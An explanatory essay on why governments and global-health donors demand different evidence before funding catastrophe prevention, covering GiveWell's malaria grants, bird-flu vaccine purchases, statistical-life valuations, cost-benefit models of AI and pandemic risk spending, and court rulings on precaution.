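# Why governments and philanthropists ask for different evidence before paying to prevent catastrophes

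## What is an evidence bar, and where do the two differ?

An evidence bar is what a funder requires before paying: a certain kind of evidence and a minimum benefit per dollar. Governments routinely buy protection against wars, pandemics and terrorist attacks without any trial showing that it will work. An influential group of donors, most of them active in global health, prefers programmes that have been tested in trials and compares other causes with them. The difference matters most for dangers that are rare and hard to test, such as a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence.

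### A malaria grant and a vaccine reserve

In May 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell is an American non-profit that researches charities and directs donors' money to the most cost-effective ones it can find. According to its *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant will buy 92 million insecticide-treated nets for campaigns between 2027 and 2029 and avert about 67,000 deaths.

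The case for nets starts from randomized trials, which assign people or places by chance to receive a programme or not, then compare outcomes. In a typical net trial, researchers randomly choose which villages get treated nets, then count malaria cases and child deaths in both groups. GiveWell relies mainly on a 2018 review of 23 such trials by Pryce and colleagues, published by Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence. Pryce and colleagues estimate that treated nets reduce child mortality by 17%.

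Besides the trial results, GiveWell needed estimates of how many Congolese children die of malaria, how quickly nets wear out there, and how many nets other funders would have paid for anyway. It thinks about half of the 92 million nets would have reached people without the grant. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains how GiveWell's staff checked the trial results locally. They compared neighboring households on opposite sides of a province border, where only one province had recently handed out nets. Malaria infections and child deaths were lower on the side with the recent nets. The provinces weren't randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it comes from the place where the money will go.

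The trials are also ageing, and most of those on nets date from the 1990s and early 2000s. When GiveWell (2025) paid the Institute for Replication to request the data behind 182 papers on its four leading programmes, only 10 of the 115 authors contacted replied, and none of the 10 had worked on nets. One vitamin A researcher thought rodents might have eaten some of the records.

The British government made a very different kind of purchase in December 2024. *UK secures H5 influenza vaccine to boost pandemic preparedness* announced a contract for more than five million doses of vaccine against H5 influenza, a bird flu. The government would use them only if the virus began to spread among humans, and it had no evidence that this was happening. Nearly two years later, there had still been no such outbreak. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes three American infections, one of them fatal,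 all in people who worked on dairy farms. Investigators had found no sign of transmission from person to person. The European Commission's *Commission secures access to 665,000 doses of zoonotic influenza vaccines* (2024) had announced a similar purchase months before the British one, made jointly for fifteen countries, with an option on 40 million more doses.

Governments have some evidence when they buy such vaccines. In *Zoonotic Influenza Vaccine Seqirus*, the European Medicines Agency describes a study of 3,372 people for one H5 vaccine from the same manufacturer. Three weeks after the second dose, around 90% of those under 60 and 80% of those over 60 had antibody levels that the agency regards as protective. But the study did not measure illness, and according to the prescribing information for another of the manufacturer's H5 vaccines, published in the medicines database emc, researchers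 have not established any antibody level that reliably indicates protection against H5 strains. A government that buys the vaccine therefore has data on the immune response but has to rely on judgement for the rest, including whether the pandemic will come and whether its strain will resemble the one in the vaccine.

The FDA, which licenses medicines in the United States, has a formal rule for approving drugs when it would be unethical to test their efficacy on people and field trials are not feasible. It used this rule, called the Animal Rule, to approve the smallpox drug TPOXX in 2018. Smallpox no longer circulates, so there were no patients to enrol in a trial.

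### Kind of evidence and benefit per dollar

A funder can set the two parts of an evidence bar independently. One funder could require repeated randomized trials but pay generously for modest benefits. Another could accept expert judgement about an event that has never happened, but only if the possible benefit is enormous.

To compare benefits, a funder needs a common unit. Many health funders use the healthy life-year, which is one year lived in full health, so a treatment that gives a patient ten extra years at half of full health yields five. GiveWell (2026) ties its own unit to income, defining one unit as the value of doubling a year's consumption for someone who lives on $2.15 a day. Its benchmark is giving cash to such people, which produces about 0.003 units per dollar, or one unit for every $300 or so. Since May 2026, a programme has had to look at least six times as good as the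 benchmark to qualify, and GiveWell's best guess for the Congolese nets is 16 times.

GiveWell may lower this threshold when it expects to have more money and raise it when it expects less, so the threshold depends on what else the money could buy rather than on a fixed view of what a life is worth. GiveWell also calls the estimates that go into it "extremely rough". The middle half of its projected range for the net grant, its best-evidenced large grant, runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times the benchmark. That projection gives the grant a somewhat more than one-in-four chance of falling below the threshold.

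Governments more often use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money. A flood wall that costs £10 million and prevents £15 million of damage has a net benefit of £5 million, so it passes. When a policy saves lives, the analyst has to put a price on them, and governments and donors choose very different prices.

Both sides also reason in expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. Funders who favour trials depend on this reasoning when, for instance, they decide whether to pay for a trial, although it is often associated with speculative causes. In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, a set of slides, the GiveWell programme officer Brown considers a study that costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of a favourable result. If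 it succeeds, GiveWell moves $10 million a year for ten years from programmes ten times as good as cash to one that is eleven times as good. The move gains about 34,000 units of value a year, so a 30% chance of it is worth about 10,000 a year, or about 100,000 over ten years before discounting. Spending the $2 million directly on programmes at ten times cash would produce about 67,000. The study is therefore the better use of the money, but this conclusion depends on the 30% figure, which had to be estimated without a trial.

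### The main funders

GiveWell (2026) begins its research by looking for programmes that are both cost-effective and backed by strong evidence. It then recommends a short list of Top Charities, of which there are currently four:

- the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies nets;
- Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive medicine in the malaria season;
- Helen Keller Intl, for its vitamin A supplements;
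- New Incentives, which pays small sums of cash to encourage infant vaccination.

GiveWell assesses every programme it considers on four general criteria: evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, room for more funding, and transparency. *Our Criteria for Top Charities* (2016), an older version of the rules, explained the evidence criterion as a preference for programmes "studied rigorously and ideally repeatedly". A Top Charity has to meet four more conditions, which GiveWell set out when it shortened the list. GiveWell must have supported the programme for at least a year, with one grant of $10 million or several that total $20 million. The programme must offer a high likelihood of significant impact rather than a low likelihood of enormous impact. The case for funding it must normally rest on its direct benefit rather than on what GiveWell would learn. It must also have funding gaps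 that clear the current cost-effectiveness threshold.

Deworming lost its place among GiveWell's top charities because it did not meet the condition about likelihood. Pills against intestinal worms are very cheap, and GiveWell sees a small chance that treated children earn much more as adults, so deworming was still cost-effective enough to fund. GiveWell said it expected to keep funding it from a separate pool for work it is less sure about.

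Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the other large funder in this part of philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has historically been the largest single donor to the programmes GiveWell recommends. It pledged them $300 million for 2023 to 2025 and helped to pay for the Congolese nets. It also deliberately funds untested work, an approach it calls hits-based giving. It backs many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the failures. Part of that money goes to AI risk work, which is research, policy work and institution-building intended to reduce the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI.

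Several government bodies share the job of appraisal. The British Treasury publishes a manual, the Green Book, on how departments should assess spending proposals. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence weighs the cost of new medicines against the healthy life-years they add, and advises the health service in England on which to buy. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget examines agencies' budget requests and reviews the cost-benefit analyses behind major regulations. Medicines regulators such as the FDA judge only whether a product is safe and effective, and leave others to decide whether it is worth the money.

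### Where the simple contrast breaks down

It is tempting to say that philanthropists want trials and governments do not. Neither half of that is accurate.

GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. The four Top Charities received $125 million (about 29%), and other programmes received $303 million (71%). This was the first year in which most of the money went to other programmes; the year before, Top Charities had received about three quarters. GiveWell attributes the change to how much its Top Charities needed in 2025, and says its opinion of them has not meaningfully changed. A single grant can shift the proportions a great deal, and the Congolese net grant of May 2026 is more than twice what all four Top Charities received in 2025.

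According to GiveWell, much of the 71% paid for malnutrition treatment, iron supplements, syphilis screening and cleaner water, which are conventional health programmes with research behind them. Some of it paid for work that is harder to test, such as efforts to change government policy. The figure shows that GiveWell applies its strictest conditions to a minority of its spending in some years, not that the rest is untested. GiveWell still usually begins with academic studies, especially randomized trials, and adjusts from there.

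Governments run and fund many trials, and require them for most new medicines. In the late 1990s Mexico's government chose by lot which villages would be first to join its cash-transfer programme, Progresa, so that it could measure the effects. During the Covid-19 pandemic Britain used public money to fund the RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned hospital patients to candidate treatments and found that a cheap steroid reduced deaths. The UK government's collection of aid research includes *Insecticide-treated bed nets and curtains for preventing malaria* (2004), an earlier edition of the Cochrane review that GiveWell now relies on. Governments also help pay for the nets in DRC, both directly and through the Global Fund, an international health fund that gets most of its money from states.

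Some of the apparent difference between governments and donors is a difference between common harms and rare ones. Nets and bird-flu vaccine have different buyers, but they also protect against different kinds of danger. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so researchers can hand out nets and count deaths within a few seasons. Researchers could also test Covid treatments once the disease had filled the hospitals, as they did in the RECOVERY trial. No one can count the deaths that a vaccine prevents in a pandemic that has not begun.

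The comparison here is between global health donors who favour evidence from trials and government programmes for rare disasters, not between philanthropy and government in general. The puzzle is why these donors hesitate to pay for disaster prevention on terms that governments accept every year, even though neither can test it in a trial.

### Six explanations and how to test them

The simplest explanation is that governments and donors put different prices on a life. A government that values each life highly can justify paying for measures that are unlikely to work, while a donor with cheaper ways to save lives cannot. This would lead governments to spend more for the same benefit, but it gives them no reason to accept a weaker kind of evidence. A duty to protect their citizens might. If so, we would expect governments to act on weaker evidence when a threat is to their own citizens than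 when it is to people abroad.

Other explanations concern who benefits from prevention and who holds the funder accountable. Prevention is often a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid, and one person's use does not diminish it. If that explains the difference, donors should leave the largest programmes to the state and look for gaps that the state has missed. If accountability to voters explains it, government spending should follow the disasters that voters remember or fear, whatever the expected value.

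The last two explanations concern donors. Some donors compare every cause with proven aid, meaning programmes (mostly in global health) whose effects researchers have measured in trials. They should be harder to persuade to fund prevention than equally generous donors who never make the comparison. Other donors want attributable impact, a result they can trace to their own gift and that would not have happened without it. They should avoid prevention even when they accept that its expected value is high, because a disaster that doesn't happen leaves little to trace.

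Each explanation has implications for what evidence a funder accepts and how much it spends. AI offers a further test, because funders began spending on it more recently than on malaria or influenza, and there is no past AI catastrophe from which to estimate the odds. If governments act out of a duty to protect, they should spend more on AI risk once ministers see AI as a threat to the public, whether or not there have been trials. If donors hold back because they compare such work with proven aid, those who came to philanthropy through global health should be slower to fund it than other donors.

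## How much of the difference is the price put on a life?

The US government values a life at thousands of times what GiveWell's top charities spend to save one. Some of what looks like a lower standard of proof in government is therefore a willingness to pay more per life saved.

### What governments pay

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. A government uses this figure to value small reductions in many people's risk of death that add up to one expected life saved. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death, and it does not limit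 what a state will spend to rescue a particular person.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to find out what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Researchers can ask them, or observe their choices, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to rely on surveys. Because what people would pay depends on what they can afford, the value put on a life rises with incomes as well as prices. The US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million for 2012.

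Governments pay much less to save a life in health care. Shulman and Thornley cite a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per healthy life-year for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) at the time they wrote. If an average adult has 40 years left, that is around £1 million per life. American researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000 per healthy life-year, which dates from the mid-1990s. The American transport figure, spread over the same 40 years, is about $355,000 per year of life. Shulman and Thornley argue that neither health threshold has a principled basis and that better estimates of what people would pay are higher.

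One practical reason for the health service's lower price is its limited budget, which means that money for a new drug comes out of other patients' treatment. When a transport department writes a safety rule, carmakers and their customers bear most of the cost, so the rule doesn't use up a fixed budget.

### What donors pay

Donors have limited budgets too. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost per life saved by the grants it directed in 2022 to 2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for mosquito nets.

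These are averages, and the most GiveWell will pay to save a life is higher. GiveWell estimated that one grant for nets in the Congolese province of Ituri cost $3,700 per life saved and was 16 times as cost-effective as its cash benchmark. A similar programme that only just met the current threshold of six times the benchmark would cost about $9,900 per life saved. This conversion is rough, because GiveWell also counts benefits other than lives saved. The grants it made in 2025, when the threshold was eight times the benchmark, averaged 16 times.

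The large Congolese grant described earlier works out at about $4,100 per death averted. But the grant covers only around 30% of the cost of distributing the nets, according to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*. Most of the rest should come from the Global Fund, so the $4,100 figure leaves out a large share of the total cost.

Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026, in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, that its global health and wellbeing programme would raise the most it pays per healthy life-year from about $50 to about $100. At the new limit, the programme would pay up to about $6,000 to save a child's life if the child goes on to have 60 healthy years.

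| Funder | Price threshold | Rough price per life |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million per statistical life | $14.2 million |
| NICE, as cited by Shulman and Thornley | £20,000–£30,000 per healthy life-year | £0.8–£1.2 million (40 years) |
| GiveWell | Six times its cash benchmark | About $10,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, global health and wellbeing | $100 per healthy life-year | $6,000 (60 years) |

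Donors can value the people they help highly and still pay low prices. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* reports that most studies find people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one more healthy year. For someone earning $50,000, that is between $25,000 and $500,000, and Coefficient uses a value of about $100,000. This is well above NICE's price and within a factor of four of the American transport figure. But Coefficient will pay no more than about a thousandth of that $100,000, because it can find enough programmes at that price to use up its budget.

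### The break-even probability

For a programme against a rare disaster, the price of a life determines how much the programme has to achieve. The break-even probability is the smallest reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would make a programme worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (lives at stake × price per life)

In a hypothetical case, a programme costs $1 billion and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people. If Americans die at the same rate as everyone else in a world of 9 billion, 183 million of the dead are American. An American official who counts only American lives, at $14.2 million each, values those lives at about $2,600 trillion. To that official, the programme is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by at least about 4 in 10 million. A donor who counts everyone and will pay $5,000 a life values the 5 billion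 lives at $25 trillion, and needs a cut of at least about 4 in 100,000.

| Price per life | Counting 183 million Americans | Counting all 5 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million | 4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 100 million |
| $5,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 4 in 100,000 |

The official's price per life is 2,840 times the donor's, but the donor counts 27 times as many lives by including foreigners. That reduces the gap to a factor of about 100, or about 50 if the donor's price is $10,000 a life, which is close to GiveWell's actual threshold. If the official also counted foreigners, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the damage from carbon emissions, the gap would again equal the full difference in price.

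A factor of 100 greatly changes how sure each funder has to be that a programme will work. Suppose experts agree that the programme would cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 if it worked, but disagree about whether it would work at all. The donor should pay only if the chance of it working is at least 40%, while 0.4% is enough for the official. Both are applying the same rule to the same facts, though an observer might conclude that the official has lower standards of evidence.

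Neither the official nor the philanthropist could get trial evidence for such small changes in risk, whatever the price. The official can act on a weaker argument because the government puts a higher price on a life.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley use official prices for a life to argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes. They set aside the interests of future generations, which supporters of such work often invoke, and ask whether the spending would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

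"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" starts with the size of the risk, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, 3% for one caused by an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make a risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so on these estimates the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

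Then they put together a package of measures and add up the cost over a decade:

- about $176 billion for the pandemic programme in President Biden's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten;
- about $122 billion for a national system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens;
- up to $10 billion for measures against nuclear war;
- up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance;
- $0.8 billion for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention.

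The total is $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Their calculation of the benefit has five steps.

1. The package cuts the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. Each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
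4. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and analysts discount it at 7% a year, the highest official rate, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost by about 60%. Shulman and Thornley chose several of these figures to be cautious. Their best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which raises the benefit to more than five times the cost. With the department's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

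The result depends heavily on which government price Shulman and Thornley use. When they repeat the cautious calculation at $100,000 per healthy life-year, roughly the old American health threshold updated for inflation and growth, the benefit falls to $412 billion. At the old threshold of $50,000, it would be about half that, so the package as a whole would fail, although they believe many of its measures would still pass.

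A donor who counts everyone and ignores discounting would look at the cost per life. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is far less than an American road safety rule is allowed to cost per life saved, but about eight times GiveWell's threshold. If the cut is 0.5 percentage points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, close enough to the threshold that the best parts of the package might meet it. The difference in the price put on a life can therefore lead funders to opposite decisions from the same estimates, but only if they accept the lower estimate of what the package can do.

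No one has measured what the package can do. Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space for a full defence of the 0.1-point figure, so they ask the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds that differ from ours only in the things we are uncertain about. They think it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in every thousand. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand but adds no evidence for it. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about one world in 1,600. It is hard to see how imagining worlds could show whether the true figure was one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

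Ord himself raised this objection in the comments on *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, the version of the chapter posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good cost-effectively. He said that analysts usually disapprove of basing large spending decisions on speculative estimates. He also objected that the calculation tests the average value of the package, while cost-benefit analysis requires each part to be worth its own cost. If the average only just passes and the parts vary widely, the weaker ones will fail. The argument is also weaker outside America. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and, by Ord's estimate, values a life at about a fifth as much, so the same package would bring Britain about a twenty-fifth of the benefit.

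Thornley agreed that the point about averages was important, but replied that less cautious assumptions would probably let every measure pass. That is a fair answer for the United States but not for Britain acting alone, because even the most favourable ratio, a little over 20 to 1, falls below 1 when divided by 25. Thornley suggested that smaller countries could share the cost, and Ord answered that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

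Thornley said, correctly, that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. A funder who maximizes expected value should act on such an estimate. But it is hard to get an unbiased estimate of what prevention can achieve, because the people making the estimates often already believe in prevention, and there is no record of past results to check their estimates against.

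Shulman and Thornley have a better answer for pandemics. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. The 1% comes from the historical record, and no comparable record exists for an AI catastrophe, which would be unprecedented. They still have to assume that the measures would cut the pandemic risk by a fifth, which they consider easily achievable.

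The argument can hold even with lower estimates of the risk. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. It finds that even quite low forecasts justify high spending if sufficiently cost-effective ways of reducing the risk exist.

### Jones's model of AI spending

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks the same question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with Covid-19. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay up to $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to remove a 1% risk of death.

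How much of that is worth spending depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk, and the best division satisfies this equation:

share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. If 1% more spending lowers a 1% risk by 0.01% of its level, the product of effectiveness, risk and value of life is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8% of income.

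The full model's main assumptions about AI are that the risk is 1% and arrives once, after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With these values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a January 2026 article by Gilson for Stanford's business school.

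The best amount to spend is zero in the runs that combine a low risk with ineffective spending, and Jones's baseline is not far from those runs. He shows that if spending were five times less effective than he assumes, the best amount would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero, and he has no data to rule this out. His random draws treat every level of effectiveness between almost none and almost complete as equally likely, so the share of runs that favour spending partly depends on that assumption.

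The evidence only loosely limits guesses about how much risk a given sum would remove. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to remove 0.1 percentage points of risk, while Jones expects a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, to remove 0.25 points. Per dollar, the first assumption is about thirty times as optimistic as the second. Shulman and Thornley cover three dangers and a much smaller sum, and the first dollars spent probably do more good than later ones, but no data show how much of the gap these differences explain.

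In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the same parameter. He also asked what the investment would consist of. During the pandemic, it was clear how people reduced the risk and what they gave up to do so. Most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it, so people would have to postpone or give up some of its benefits. Jones's model leaves out this loss.

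Some of the spending might even do harm, although in Jones's model more spending never raises the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post about Jones's work, noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. (Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000.)

The March 2025 version of the paper also seems to undercount the cost, by including only one year of spending but ten years of risk reduction. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of income, or $134,000 per person at Jones's figure of $85,000 for GDP per head. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The spending costs about four times what it buys. If the model included all ten years of spending, the best amount at the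 baseline would be zero. Some spending would again be worthwhile at a risk of 5%, and Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the finding that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios looks unreliable.

Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was, only that it was far above current spending, and that a 1% risk was enough to justify large sums. In the abstract of the published chapter, he makes his estimate of 5% of GDP a year conditional on how effective the spending is. His reply deals better with doubts about the size of the risk than with doubts about whether the spending would work. A small chance of a very large loss is a good reason to look for ways to prevent it, but whether to spend $310 billion a year on the ways already known depends on how well they work.

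### What governments pay in practice

If governments applied the official price of a life to catastrophes, they would already be spending much more to prevent them. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) tested this with asteroids, which also threaten everyone and which scientists understand much better than AI. Chevalier put the cost of America's recent asteroid defence at $3 billion, a generous estimate. She guessed that it had halved the risk of a strike fatal to the country or a large part of it, a reduction of about 12 in a million over ten years. Across 340 million people, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each.

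Jones's comparable benchmark is $7.5 million. Chevalier's estimate depends on her guess about effectiveness, and she notes that several adjustments, such as adding the cost of continued monitoring, would raise the figure. She still concludes that spending is probably low by official standards. She suggests that the public may not regard extinction as equal to the sum of the individual deaths, or that people may find it hard to judge very small risks.

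The government seems to have paid $750,000 per life, which is less than the official figure but still about 75 times GiveWell's threshold. At the official figure, spending on asteroids would be about ten times what Chevalier found. A government that puts a high value on a life can justify funding prevention with a slim chance of success, but evidently it isn't obliged to fund it.

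## Does a duty to protect let governments act on less proof?

A duty to protect helps explain why officials act on unproven dangers, but it does much less to explain why they pay for untested remedies.

The argument is that a government taxes people, forbids them to raise private armies and controls the borders, so it has to provide protection that they can't arrange for themselves. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that subjects have to obey a sovereign only for as long as the sovereign can protect them. If officials learn of a credible danger and wait years for a trial of the remedy, people the state promised to protect may die, whereas a donor who waits has usually made no such promise. On this view, officials can act without trial results if they know that the danger is credible and the response is reasonable.

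Courts have had to decide how credible the danger must be, mostly when companies challenged a rule and sometimes when families sued a state that had done nothing.

### How much proof of a danger courts require

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to control any additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable.

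In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the agency by five votes to four. The majority accepted the agency's test, "a significant risk of harm". They reasoned that danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can justify action as well as a large chance of a lesser one. This is close to expected-value reasoning.

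The judges also explained why better evidence was unavailable. Americans had breathed lead at 1970s levels for 20 years at most, while the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone was exposed, so researchers had no control group. People also took in lead from food and old paint, which made it hard to isolate the effect of cars. Giving volunteers harmful doses would have been unethical. The EPA relied on animal experiments, studies of whole populations and limited laboratory work with people. The D.C. Circuit allowed it to draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and suspected relationships, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

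Another part of the same Act set a stricter standard. The EPA had to find that a pollutant actually harmed people before listing it for national air-quality limits. The judges thought this reasonable because a listing forced every state to draw up plans to meet the limits, whatever the cost. In both parts, Congress was protecting the same public from the same kind of harm, so the duty to protect cannot explain the difference. The disruption a mistake would cause apparently mattered too.

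In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level from 10 parts per million to 1, though it had little evidence of harm at 10. The agency's policy was to presume that no level of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

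Justice Stevens's lead opinion put the burden of proof back on OSHA, which had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" posed a significant risk. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, while a one-in-a-billion chance clearly was not, and he left the range between them to the agency. OSHA could therefore act even if any given worker would probably not fall ill, as long as it had good evidence that the chance of death was large enough to be significant. That evidence did not have to approach scientific certainty.

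The stakes in the benzene case were modest. OSHA estimated that its rule would lower exposures for about 35,000 workers and cost $266 million in equipment, plus about $34 million a year after the first year. Industry witnesses estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If the rule had prevented all of them, the recurring cost alone would have been around $100 million per death in late-1970s dollars. But the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide in that case whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits, and a year later it upheld cotton dust limits that OSHA had set without doing so.

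European Union law gives authorities more freedom to act against uncertain risks. Under the precautionary principle, they may take protective measures before scientists have established how serious a risk is. In December 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers put in animal feed to promote growth. Officials feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to the drugs and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people.

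Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reports that the EU's expert committee on animal nutrition disagreed, finding that one of the drugs, virginiamycin, posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify the ban Denmark had already imposed. Danish doctors did not yet use that class of antibiotic on people. When Denmark sent a new study on live rats, the committee replied that the study contained nothing new.

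Pfizer, the world's only maker of virginiamycin, sued and lost in 2002. The EU's Court of First Instance held that the authorities did not have to wait for conclusive evidence, particularly because antibiotic resistance is almost irreversible. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, and had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. If they rejected their experts' opinion, they had to give reasons of comparable scientific quality. Segnana agrees with the judges that politicians should decide which risks are acceptable, because scientific advisers have no democratic mandate. The European Court of Justice later repeated, in a case about novel foods, that authorities could not rely on purely hypothetical reasoning.

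These decisions all concern what a government may do, but in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights ruled on what a government must do. The case arose from a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip on 28 April 1993. The explosion caused a landslide of refuse that killed 39 people in a neighbouring slum, including nine members of Maşallah Öneryıldız's family. According to Quimbee's summary of the case for law students, a report had found two years earlier that the area broke regulations and exposed residents to several hazards.

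In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, the court held that the right to life obliges states to take appropriate steps to safeguard everyone within their jurisdiction. Turkey had violated that right because its authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to life. The state owed this duty even though the residents had built their homes without permission.

*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) extended the reasoning to natural hazards. Mudslides regularly struck Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus. Despite repeated warnings, the authorities had failed to repair a damaged dam or set up observation posts before the fatal mudslides of July 2000. The judges found that Russia had violated the right to life, but added that the duty to protect must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on officials who have to set priorities with limited resources.

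The legal duty is therefore strictest when the evidence of danger is already strong. When a danger is uncertain, the law mostly permits officials to act but rarely requires them to. Britain bought bird-flu vaccine in response to an uncertain danger. A moral duty may have persuaded ministers to buy it, but these judgments would not have required them to.

### What officials use instead of trials

A near miss is often the most persuasive evidence that a danger is real. On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear, and the US government responded by speeding up its purchase of full-body scanners for airports. The attempt proved that terrorists could get such a device on board, but not that scanners would stop the next one. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that it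 was unclear whether the scanners would have detected the Detroit bomber's explosives.

Intelligence can reveal a plot before there is even a near miss, but outsiders can rarely check that intelligence. The United States and Britain justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly with intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors then failed to find the weapons.

For dangers without a recent precedent, officials turn to models and expert judgement. Britain's National Risk Register relies on departments and outside experts to estimate the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger. In the benzene case, the industry's estimate of two deaths came from a model that extrapolated from heavily exposed workers to lightly exposed ones. OSHA replied that the data were too poor for such a calculation. This counted against OSHA, because without any estimate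 it could not say whether the risk was significant. The justices would have accepted an estimate made with an imperfect method.

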